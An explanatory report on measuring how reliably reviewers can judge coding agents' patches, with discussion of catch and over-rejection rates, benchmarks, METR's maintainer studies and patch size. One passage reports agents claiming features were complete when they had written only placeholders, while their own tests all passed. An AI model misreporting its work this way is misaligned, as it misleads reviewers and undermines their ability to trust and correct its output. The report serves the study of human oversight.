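# Measuring how reviewable AI agents' outputs are

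## What reviewability is and how it differs from task success

Reviewability is how reliably a given reviewer, with given evidence and a given amount of time, can tell whether a piece of work is correct. The question comes up whenever someone has to decide whether to use an AI system's finished work. Coding agents, AI systems that write and change software, are convenient to study because there is an exact record of what changed and a computer can run the result.

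Programmers keep a program's text files and their history in a repository. A coding agent starts from a request in ordinary language, often a bug report. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), the agent can search the repository, edit files, run tests and propose a patch, working in an isolated environment. The patch is the set of lines the agent adds to or removes from the code. It may be one line long or several thousand.

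Someone usually looks at a patch before it joins the main code. The author, human or agent, submits the patch with a description as a pull request, which others can comment on. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request on the code-hosting site gathers the description, discussion, automated check results and changed lines in one place. Code review is the process of reading all this and deciding whether to accept the change. According to *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), developers review code to detect defects, enforce project standards and maintain long-term code quality.

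Researchers mostly score agents without having anyone review the output. For code, they can run tests, which are small programs that run the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from real bug reports on GitHub, hide some tests from the agent and run them on the finished patch. If these hidden tests pass, the task counts as a success. Task success therefore means that the output meets the benchmark's own criterion, which can be checked without reading the patch.

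### The same patch, different reviewers

Django, a toolkit for building websites in Python, has a filter called "isnull" that finds database records with an empty field. The filter is meant to take True or False, and a bug report asked whether Django should refuse anything else. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one agent's attempt. The agent added a test and code that refuses any value not in the list "True, False". The patch looks fine, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so 1 still gets through and a hidden test fails.

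A programmer who has met this quirk of Python may see the fault in seconds. A programmer who works mainly in another language will probably approve the patch, and so will a manager who cannot program. If the manager also has the record of a run in which Django accepted the number 1, they can reject the patch without understanding any of its code. If the second programmer has an hour instead of two minutes, they may find the fault by trying some odd values. The patch is the same in every case, so its reviewability also depends on who reviews it, what evidence they have and how much time they have.

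Real reviewers differ in these ways. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that experienced developers prefer to inspect code details, while novices may rely on plain-language explanations and visible results. Who wrote the code also matters. A developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found agent-written code much harder to understand than their own, simply because they had not written it.

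Wang and colleagues also define reviewability formally, under the name verifiability, as the expected value of *A*(*s*, *y*), where *s* is the reviewer's verdict on an output, *y* is the true label, and *A* is a measure of agreement such as accuracy. To use this as a measurement, a study must also specify what evidence the reviewer sees and the review budget, which is the time allowed per output and any other limits, such as whether the reviewer may run the code. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave people 45 seconds to judge each of an AI model's solutions to school maths problems. A result obtained with that budget might not hold if reviewers had ten minutes.

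The natural measure of a single patch's reviewability is the share of comparable reviewers who reach the right verdict. If twenty Python programmers each get five minutes with the isnull patch and six correctly reject it, its reviewability under those conditions is 30%.

### Four cases

An output can be correct but hard to review, or wrong but easy to review. The table shows four possible patches for the isnull request, to be reviewed by a Python programmer who has ten minutes and does not know the quirk about the number 1. The agent actually wrote the faulty patch on the right; the other three are illustrations.

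| | Easy for this reviewer to judge | Hard for this reviewer to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | One new line checks that the value is of the True-or-False type. A test tries 1, a word and True, and anyone can run it. | The same line sits inside a 600-line rewrite of the filter code across nine files, with no new tests. |
| **Faulty** | The new check refuses every value except False. Existing tests that use True now fail, and the pull request shows the failures. | The new check looks for the value in the list "True, False". It reads well, it comes with a test, and 1 gets through. |

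Hidden tests give both correct patches the same mark and both faulty patches the same mark, but the patches affect reviewers very differently. The faulty patch with failing tests does little harm, since the reviewer sends it back within a minute. The correct rewrite takes much more effort to check, so the reviewer can spend the afternoon on it, turn down good work, or approve it on trust. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, expects reviewers to approve on trust, because checking a large change with weak tests can take far more effort than clicking approve. A reviewer who gets used to doing this will also approve the faulty patch that reads well, which then reaches users.

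Experimental evidence indicates that an output's reviewability can change while its correctness stays fixed. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants reviewed a code change, which included accepting or rejecting a proposed revision. The experimenters varied the complexity of the code and controlled for whether the revision was correct. Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. Telling them that a human or an AI had written the revision had no statistically supported effect.

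### Catch rate and over-rejection rate

Two rates summarise how a reviewer does on a set of outputs with known labels. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects. The over-rejection rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the reviewer rejects. Written as probabilities:

- catch rate = P(reject | faulty)
- over-rejection rate = P(reject | acceptable)

Either rate is worthless alone. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, and one who accepts everything has a perfect over-rejection rate; neither has to open the file. Plain accuracy does not solve the problem, because it depends on the mix of outputs. Suppose an agent submits 100 patches, of which 80 are correct and 20 faulty:

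| Reviewer | Catch rate | Over-rejection rate | Accuracy | Balanced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| Rejects half at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rejects 12 faulty and 8 correct patches | 60% | 10% | 84% | 75% |

The reviewer in the bottom row caught most of the faults but is barely more accurate than the one who accepts everything, at 84% against 80%. The last column corrects for this by showing balanced agreement, which is the average of the share of faulty outputs rejected and the share of correct outputs accepted. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports this measure for AI reviewers. Every strategy that ignores the content of the patch scores 50%, whatever share of the patches is faulty. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and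 faulty outputs gives the same information. A gap of zero means that the verdicts carry no information about which patches are faulty, and in the bottom row the gap is 50 percentage points.

In practice, AI reviewers err in both directions. In one of the tests by Guo, Gu and colleagues, an AI reviewer working from organised but unchecked notes rejected 91% of the faulty patches, but also 86% of the acceptable ones. The AI reviewers in the experiment by Shen and colleagues rejected too few wrong patches. Over all models and settings, their catch rate was 41% (205 of 495 reviews of wrong patches) and their over-rejection rate was 9% (27 of 315 reviews of correct patches). The two tests used different patches and reviewers, so the figures don't show which set-up is better. However, the 91% or the 9% would be misleading if reported without the other rate from the same test.

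Some studies also let reviewers answer "uncertain". Guo, Gu and colleagues keep these answers in the denominators of both rates, so a reviewer who answers "uncertain" about a faulty patch is counted as not having caught it. Studies also need to report the share of "uncertain" answers, because a reviewer could keep over-rejection low by declining to decide the difficult cases.

### Maintainability, explainability and readability

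Maintainability is how easy the code will be to change later. Suppose an agent fixes a fault by pasting the same three-line check into five places. A reviewer can confirm each copy quickly, so the patch is reviewable, but the next person to change the rule must find all five. A careful redesign can make the code easier to change for years but leave the reviewer with a very large patch to check today. Since ordinary code review covers both concerns, a study has to tell its reviewers which one to judge. Otherwise a reviewer may reject a correct patch because it is untidy, and the study will count this in its over-rejection rate as a mistake about correctness. Shen and colleagues told their AI reviewers to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, and to treat remarks on style as feedback.

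Explainability concerns the reasoning behind an output. Kirchner and colleagues contrast it with legibility, their word for being clear and easy to check. An explanation describes how the model reasoned, whether the reasoning is right or wrong, while legibility lets someone verify the solution without considering how the model arrived at it. An output can have either one without the other. For example, an agent could report faithfully that it checked the value against the list "True, False" because those are the only two permitted values. A reader persuaded by this honest account would approve a faulty patch.

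An output is easier to review when the reviewer has a practical way to find out if it is wrong. Jarmak gives the example of an agent that changes how a program retries a failed operation. Given the maximum number of attempts, a list of the errors that trigger a retry, and a test that runs the program through failure and recovery, a reviewer can check whether the retries ever stop without relying on the agent's word. A paragraph on why the new timing prevents overload is less useful because it only describes why the change might be right.

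Readability is how easily a person can follow the text of the code. It helps reviewers, but it isn't always enough. The isnull patch is very readable, yet anyone who does not know how Python compares numbers with True will miss its fault, even when reading carefully. Code that is hard to read can also be easy to check. A reviewer who cannot follow a dense sorting routine can still run it on thousands of random lists and see whether each comes out in order.

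### The case for measuring it

An agent with an 80% success score fails one task in five, and the score doesn't measure whether a user can tell which one. Suppose two such agents each submit 100 patches to a different team, and each team's reviewers wrongly reject 8 of the 80 correct ones. The reviewers catch 18 of the first agent's 20 faulty patches but only 4 of the second's. The first team ends up with 72 correct patches and 2 faulty ones in its code, and the second with 72 correct and 16 faulty, though a leaderboard would score the two agents equally. The teams can't use hidden tests to find the faulty patches, as the benchmark does, because nobody has written such tests for their new tasks.

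Reviewers have the agent's statements and tests to go on, but both can be wrong at once. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents reported features as complete when they had written only a placeholder or part of the feature, and all the agent-written tests passed. The resulting program could at first build little beyond a simple C program, and fixing it took about another week. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61.1% reported requiring more evidence for AI-authored pull requests than for human ones, though people may check less than they say. The researchers propose evaluating coding agents by the verification burden they place on reviewers, which matters more as review becomes the bottleneck in software work.

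Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that this effort is misplaced. He claims that human review of agent code gives no real assurance, because people approve code when it looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. He proposes that an independent agent review the code and call in a human only when it flags uncertainty or a change crosses a risk threshold. He may be right about many teams, but his argument rests on a claim about how often reviewers catch defects, and settling that claim requires measuring it for both people and agents. The definition of reviewability allows either as the reviewer. Even under his proposal, people would still decide the flagged cases, which are likely to be the difficult ones.

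Measuring reviewability means measuring four things. Two are features of the agent's output: the size of the change and how the agent divides it into parts, and the quality of the accompanying explanation. The other two come from observing reviewers: whether they detect errors that an experimenter has deliberately planted in the output, and how much time and effort they spend. The first two are much easier to measure because no reviewer needs to be present, but they are evidence of reviewability only to the extent that they predict which errors reviewers catch and how much time and effort that takes.

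## What existing benchmarks and merge decisions measure

Most evaluations of coding agents run tests on the agent's output. Fewer measure whether an expert would accept it, either by asking experts or by applying criteria written by experts. Benchmarks of AI code review score the reviewer instead. A reviewability study can use data from all of these, but none measures how reliably a reviewer can tell an agent's correct patches from its faulty ones.

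### Scoring the output with tests

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people checked for quality, is a typical example. The benchmark applies the agent's patch and runs two sets of tests, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the original code and should pass if the patch fixes the bug. The "pass-to-pass" tests already pass on the original code and should still pass afterwards, so they help catch patches that break something else.

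The tests are sometimes wrong. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks have flaws. OpenAI notes that tests from a pull request can be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change and not every valid solution. A reviewability study that takes its labels from hidden tests inherits these errors. Suppose a study labels 100 patches faulty, but 8 of them are valid solutions that failed an over-strict test. A reviewer who catches 69 of the 92 faulty patches (75%) and accepts all 8 valid ones will have a measured catch rate of 69%.

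Some newer benchmarks add automated checks for requirements that ordinary tests miss. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes such requirements from reviewers' comments on real pull requests. In one task, the program must raise an error for an unsupported data type, and the extra requirement is that the error message name the type. Each of the 303 tasks has one test for the repair and another for the extra requirement. Agents running on four models produced 644 repairs that passed the first test, but 221 of these (34%) failed the second, although the agents had been given the requirement.

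*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) turned the contributor guidelines of 12 open-source projects into 823 rules that a program can check. On 500 tasks based on SWE-bench Verified, agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. The most successful model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, solved 94.4% of the tasks in one of the two set-ups but followed only 63.8% of the applicable rules.

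Some of these rules probably help reviewers. Django, for example, requires tests of a true-or-false result to compare it with exactly True or False. Python's looser assertion also passes for the number 1, so a test that follows the rule is better evidence that the code is correct. Other rules have little to do with checking the code, such as the 71-character limit on the first line of commit messages in SymPy, a mathematics library. The overall compliance rate combines both kinds.

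Two other benchmarks measure maintainability. *SWE-CI* (Zhao, 2026) has agents make dozens of rounds of changes to a project and tracks whether its tests keep passing. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) scores how wordy an agent's code becomes, and how far its structure decays, as the agent keeps extending its own work. Their measures could be useful for describing a patch, but neither benchmark involves a reviewer.

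### Scoring the reviewer

Benchmarks of AI code review do involve a reviewer. Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026), in *ReviewBench*, present GitHub's benchmark for agents that review code, which scores them on a representative set of real pull requests. The *Code Review Agent Benchmark* and the tests by Guo and colleagues also score AI reviewers. These benchmarks come closest to measuring reviewability, but they average over the wrong thing. Suppose two AI reviewers each look at faulty patches from two coding agents, with these catch rates:

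| | Agent A's faulty patches | Agent B's faulty patches | Reviewer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer X** | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| **Reviewer Y** | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| **Agent's average** | 70% | 30% | |

A code review benchmark reports the right-hand column, which shows that X is the better reviewer. The bottom row shows that both reviewers catch agent A's faults far more often than agent B's. A benchmark that pools pull requests from many authors lacks this row. To produce that row, a study has to record which agent wrote each patch, give the agents the same tasks and use the same reviewers for both. The study also needs a second table for over-rejection.

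### METR's studies of expert acceptance

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has compared test scores with expert judgement twice. In the first comparison, a small study called *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests and found none ready to merge.

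Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core functionality that the human authors' tests had missed. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the tasks. These figures are very rough because they come from only four patches. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of the projects, and they knew that an AI had written the code.

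METR's second study, from March 2026, was larger and fixed both of those problems. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the researchers were Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. They recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models: GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

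The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes. The researchers did not tell them whether a human or an AI had written each patch, and removed stray debugging files that might have counted against the agents. The blinding was imperfect because a maintainer could recognise an agent's habits or remember the human fix.

In the main analysis, maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and the researchers counted all other patches as rejected. To check this assumption, they had maintainers review 31 failed patches from 27 tasks. They found one task where the tests had failed a valid patch, so the assumption probably lowered the agents' results only slightly.

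#### The human baseline

Maintainers disagree with one another and with their past selves, so some rejections would happen however good the patch was. To estimate how many, Whitfill and colleagues slipped in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The researchers then divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is:

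34% ÷ 68% = 50%

The test scores need no such adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

After the adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even allowing for noise, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The gap appeared in all three projects and ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

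The adjustment is reasonable, but it depends on two things that the study could not establish with certainty. One is the 68% rate, which comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example between 42% and 62%.

The other is the assumption that maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. Let *q* be the share of reviewed patches that deserve acceptance, and *f* the rate at which maintainers accept the undeserving ones. The acceptance rate *a* is then:

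*a* = 0.68*q* + *f*(1 − *q*), so *q* = (*a* − *f*) / (0.68 − *f*)

If *f* is zero, this reduces to METR's division. If *f* is 10%, an acceptance rate of 34% means only 41% of the patches deserved acceptance. Estimating *f* requires patches with known faults, but the baseline contains only good ones.

#### Reasons for rejection

When maintainers requested changes, they gave a main reason. Either the patch did not solve the problem or had bugs, or it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix changed from model to model:

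- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core faults in patches that had passed.
- Claude Opus 4 won little more acceptance than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, many of its failures moved from failing the tests to falling short only on code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality.
- GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

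When a maintainer finds a bug that the tests missed, this shows that the bug could be caught, but an objection to verbose code does not show that any bug could be caught.

#### Limits

The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises the patch after getting comments. Whitfill and colleagues therefore don't claim that agents can't pass review, and they expect better prompting to solve many of the quality problems.

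The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request, though the researchers told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. They were instructed to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

The study also suggests that acceptance is improving 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, the trend is reversed. The study provides much stronger evidence that there is a gap between acceptance and test scores than that the gap is changing.

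### Rubrics that stand in for maintainers

Having maintainers review every patch is slow and expensive, so some 2026 benchmarks ask experts to write down their standards once, then grade patches against them automatically. One is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that maintainers of 36 open-source projects built the benchmark's first 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. The criteria cover whether the patch works, breaks existing code, passes the project's build and style checks, and stays within scope, as well as the quality of the code and of the agent's own tests.

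Each criterion is either a blocker, which would stop a maintainer from merging the patch, or a lesser sign of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* adds that the benchmark averages the scores from five attempts at each task. This average can be lower than the share of attempts that are mergeable, so a FrontierCode score is not an acceptance rate. For example, if two attempts fail a blocker and the other three score 90%, 80% and 70%, the agent gets 48% for the task, even though 60% of its attempts were mergeable.

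Current models still score well below full marks. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version released in October, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. The same models scored 54.6%, 53.3% and 47.6% on the previous version. The new version requires larger changes, has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one.

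These scores need some caution. Maintainers wrote the criteria, but an AI model applies the ones on code quality, and nobody has to approve the finished patch. Cognition also sells a coding agent. At launch it had no plans to publish the tasks, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the grading.

Two of the criteria are directly useful for reviewability. The scope check limits which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail. A test that passes both before and after the repair gives a reviewer no evidence that the repair did anything. Reporting these two checks separately, for correct patches and for faulty ones, would be useful because the overall score can give an out-of-scope patch the same zero whether or not it works.

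Senior SWE-Bench, from the AI data company Snorkel AI, separates working code from good code more clearly. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard gives each agent a basic solve rate, for passing all the behavioural tests, and a "tasteful" solve rate, for also clearing every quality gate. According to Snorkel AI, an AI judge scores qualities such as whether the patch is minimal and whether it fits the existing code. The models that rank 19th to 21st show how much the second rate can add:

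| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.2% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 35.8% | 17.9% |

The order of the three models reverses, but the differences in the right-hand column are too small to say much about their ranking. An expert would probably have sent back a large majority of Gemini 3.7 Flash's successes and half of GLM-5.2's, though a test-only benchmark would count each of them as a solved task.

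### Why acceptance is not reviewability

Maintainers often have good reasons to reject a patch that is easy to check. One FrontierCode task asks the agent to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, and a C++ programmer could confirm in a minute that the patch works today. It still fails a blocker and scores zero, because a later change to the function could send the first line somewhere else without the rest.

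Maintainers also accept patches without good evidence that they work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' fixes for slow code and found that, for most merged fixes that included tests, the tests also passed on the unfixed code. Rejections in public records are hard to interpret too, since *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible reason for 33.1% of those it examined.

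Even a perfectly recorded acceptance rate would not be enough. Suppose two agents each submit 100 patches, of which 60 are correct, and reviewers accept 60 patches from each:

| | Correct patches accepted | Faulty patches accepted | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Over-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent** | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| **Second agent** | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 60% | 40% | 40% |

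Both agents have the same task success and acceptance rate, but reviewers made no mistakes on the first agent's outputs and did no better than chance on the second's.

METR's March 2026 data provide part of that split. Maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches, which is an over-rejection rate if every merged patch counts as acceptable. The main sample contains no patches with known faults, so it doesn't provide a catch rate. It also doesn't show what share of reviewers judged a given patch correctly, because only one maintainer reviewed each patch.

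Researchers could still roughly estimate how often maintainers catch faults that the original tests missed. They could write a test for each alleged bug that led a maintainer to reject a patch, and check whether the patch fails it. They could then run stronger tests on the accepted patches to see how many faults the maintainers missed.

Whitfill and colleagues also had maintainers record how long each review took, how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves, and how confident they were on a scale of 1 to 10. Dividing review time by writing time shows how much work the agent saved. Ten minutes of review for a patch that would take 40 minutes to write gives a ratio of 0.25, while a ratio near 1 means that reviewing the patch takes about as long as writing it. Because several models attempted the same tasks, one could compare their ratios task by task. Maintainers may get faster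 once they have seen a task, so the comparison would have to account for review order. The researchers found no sign that order affected the verdicts, but that does not rule out an effect on time.

The confidence ratings would help to separate faults that reviewers overlook from faults that they suspect but cannot confirm. A maintainer who accepts a faulty patch with a confidence of 3 might have caught the fault with more time or a better test, while one with a confidence of 9 has no reason to look again. The human patches allow a first check, without new labels, of whether confidence is a good guide to being right. It is a poor guide if maintainers were just as confident when they rejected these patches as when they accepted them.

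## Measuring the size and division of a change

Size is the easiest feature of a patch to measure. Git, the program most software projects use to record their history, lists the files a patch changes and counts the lines it adds and removes.

Line counts depend on the conventions used. Git counts an edited line twice, as one line removed and one added. Moving a 50-line function unchanged to another file adds 100 lines to the count. Tools generate some files, such as lists of exact library versions, and few people read them line by line. A study should leave these files out, ignore changes that only affect spacing, and count tests separately from the program's own code. It also has to apply the same rules to every agent.

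### Comparing a patch with a reference

A line count means little unless one knows how much code the task needs. A reference patch gives a rough idea, so a study can divide one size by the other:

reference ratio = lines the agent adds and removes ÷ lines the reference patch adds and removes

| Reference patch | Agent's patch | Reference ratio | Extra lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 lines | 24 lines | 1.2 | 4 |
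| 20 lines | 90 lines | 4.5 | 70 |
| 300 lines | 330 lines | 1.1 | 30 |

The 90-line patch is bloated, because the human developers did the same task in 20 lines. The 330-line patch is the largest, but the developers needed 300 lines for that task, so the agent wrote only 10% more than they did.

Raw size can also penalise an agent for solving hard tasks. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks with 20-line references and five with 300-line references. One agent solves only the ten small tasks and writes 60 lines for each. Another solves all fifteen, with 24 lines for each small task and 330 for each large one. The first agent's successful patches average 60 lines and the second's average 126, so the second looks twice as bloated, even though it wrote less than half as much code on the tasks both solved. The reference ratio avoids this problem, at 3.0 for the first agent and about 1.2 for the second.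 Comparing line counts only on tasks that both agents solved would also avoid it.

The arithmetic mean of size ratios can mislead. An agent that writes four times as many lines as the reference on one task and a quarter as many on another has a mean ratio of 2.1, which suggests bloat even though the two ratios cancel out. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the ratios, gives 1.0. The median is also reasonable, since one enormous patch hardly changes it. For very small references, the number of extra lines is more informative than the ratio. Four lines against a one-line reference give a ratio of 4, but the three extra lines add little work for a reviewer.

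The reference patch is one correct solution, not necessarily the shortest. If the developers tidied up 40 lines of unrelated code while making a 20-line fix, an agent that makes only the fix gets a ratio of 0.33. A ratio well below 1 can also mean that the agent left out part of the job, so it is best to report the ratio separately for patches that pass the hidden tests and patches that fail them. SWE-bench stores the developers' tests apart from the reference patch, so a study that uses it must remove the agent's tests from the count, or the ratio will be inflated for agents that write tests.

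Files can be compared in the same way. If the reference touches two files and the agent touches those two and three others, the extra three may contain unnecessary work. GitHub's advice on reviewing agent pull requests describes a common example, new helper functions that duplicate existing ones under slightly different names. The reviewer has to read the new helpers and check whether they do the same thing as the old ones.

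The reference ratio estimates how much of a patch's size the agent could have avoided, so it is the better measure for comparing agents. It doesn't measure how much the reviewer has to read. A 330-line patch with a ratio of 1.1 still takes much more reading than a 90-line patch with a ratio of 4.5, and predicting which faults reviewers miss requires the raw size as well.

### Size and the faults that reviewers find

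The best-known evidence that the size of a change affects how well it is reviewed is a 2006 analysis by SmartBear, which sells code review software and so had a commercial interest in the subject. It examined about 2,500 reviews at the network equipment maker Cisco, covering 3.2 million lines of code by 50 developers. Reviewers recorded fewer defects per thousand lines as changes got larger, and SmartBear advised teams to keep each review under 200 lines and never to exceed 400.

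The problem with measuring defects per thousand lines is that the rate falls as changes get larger, even if reviewers record the same number of defects in every review. If they always record two, the rate is 20 per thousand lines for a 100-line change and 2 per thousand for a 1,000-line change. SmartBear also could not calculate what share of defects reviewers caught, because nobody knew how many the code contained. Large changes may have had fewer defects per line to begin with, for example because they included more routine code.

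Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli avoided both problems in a 2019 experiment by planting the faults themselves. Fifty participants, most of them professional developers, reviewed one small change and two larger ones to an open-source program, and were significantly more effective on the small one. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, describe this as evidence that larger, more complex changes hurt review performance. The small and large changes were different pieces of code, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of size from that of complexity.

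In the same experiment, the researchers measured each participant's working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once. Participants with more working memory tended to find more "delocalised" faults, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting code in different places. Working memory made almost no difference for other faults. Size might therefore matter because larger changes can require reviewers to keep more connected code in mind. If so, 300 lines of small independent edits should be easier to review than 300 lines that all depend on one another, though both have the same size score.

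### Size and merging in the AIDev dataset

Experiments like this have dozens of participants. AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub, is much larger. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) count 932,791 pull requests by five agents in AIDev's November 2025 version. Several 2026 studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from more popular projects, which includes comments and reviews. The main outcome is whether someone merged the pull request.

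Larger pull requests are somewhat less likely to be merged. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) compared merged and unmerged pull requests using Cliff's delta. Across all pairs of one merged and one unmerged pull request, this is the share in which the unmerged one is larger minus the share in which it is smaller. Delta was 0.17 for lines and 0.10 for files. Ignoring ties, 0.17 means that the unmerged pull request is larger in 58.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. By the usual thresholds, the difference is small for lines and negligible for files.

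Ehsani and colleagues also write that each additional line lowers the odds of merging by about 1%, but this doesn't match their regression. The coefficient is −0.0000028 per line, so a thousand extra lines lower the odds by about 0.3%.

Other studies of the same data mostly agree on the direction:

- Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, used the logarithm of the line count, which suits data with a few gigantic changes. Larger changes were less likely to be merged even after they controlled for which agent wrote the change and whether anyone reviewed it.
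- Destefanis and colleagues (2026), in *The Dose Makes the Agent*, treat the size of a change like the dose of a drug. According to Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, they found a negative relation between size and merging for every agent.
- Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found no significant link between merging and the number of files or directories a change touches. Each extra commit, a saved step in the history of a change, lowered the odds by about 5%.

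The result for commits varies by agent. When Yoshioka and colleagues fitted a separate model for each agent, more commits were associated with more merging for GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex, and with slightly less for Devin.

None of this shows that size makes faults harder to catch. For one thing, many of the merges involved little or no review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in the popular subset were merged within six minutes of being opened. Yoshioka and colleagues found that the same account submitted and merged the pull request in 77.5% of cases for agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% for human-written ones.

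Rejections are also hard to interpret. Ehsani and colleagues read 600 unmerged pull requests and found that 38% had received no meaningful attention from a person. Another 23% duplicated other work, and only 3% were rejected mainly because the implementation was incorrect. One maintainer did complain about size, calling the change "a LOT to review" and asking for smaller ones. This complaint is good evidence that size bothers reviewers, but it doesn't show whether size misleads them.

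The kind of task also affects a change's size and whether it is merged. In the same data, projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of changes meant to make code faster. If harder tasks lead to larger changes and more mistakes, large changes would be merged less often even if reviewers judged every change perfectly.

Better merge records would not solve this, because a merge rate, like any acceptance rate, doesn't reveal the catch rate. Suppose reviewers accept every correct patch in three groups of 100:

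| | Correct | Faulty | Faulty patches merged | Merge rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small patches** | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| **Large patches, reviewed as well** | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| **Large patches, reviewed worse** | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% |

In the middle row, the merge rate falls with patch size even though reviewers catch every fault. In the bottom row, the merge rate is the same as for small patches, but reviewers miss half the faults. A study that measured only merge rates would therefore identify the middle row as the problem instead of the bottom row.

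### Are agents' changes getting larger?

Whether agents write larger changes than people depends on whether one measures pull requests or commits. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) finds that merged agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset are smaller than merged human ones and touch fewer files. But *Agentic Much?* (2026) compares individual commits and finds that AI-assisted ones tend to add more lines in more files. Both results can be true because a pull request can contain many commits.

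Neither comparison settles whether agents write more code than they need, because the agents and the people did different tasks. Developers may give agents smaller jobs. A benchmark with reference patches avoids this problem, since the agent and the human developers solve the same task.

Reviewers seem to be getting more code to review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that lines per human-merged change at Meta rose by 105.9% in a year, and changes per developer by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the increase in changes to AI agents. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines a month. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period.

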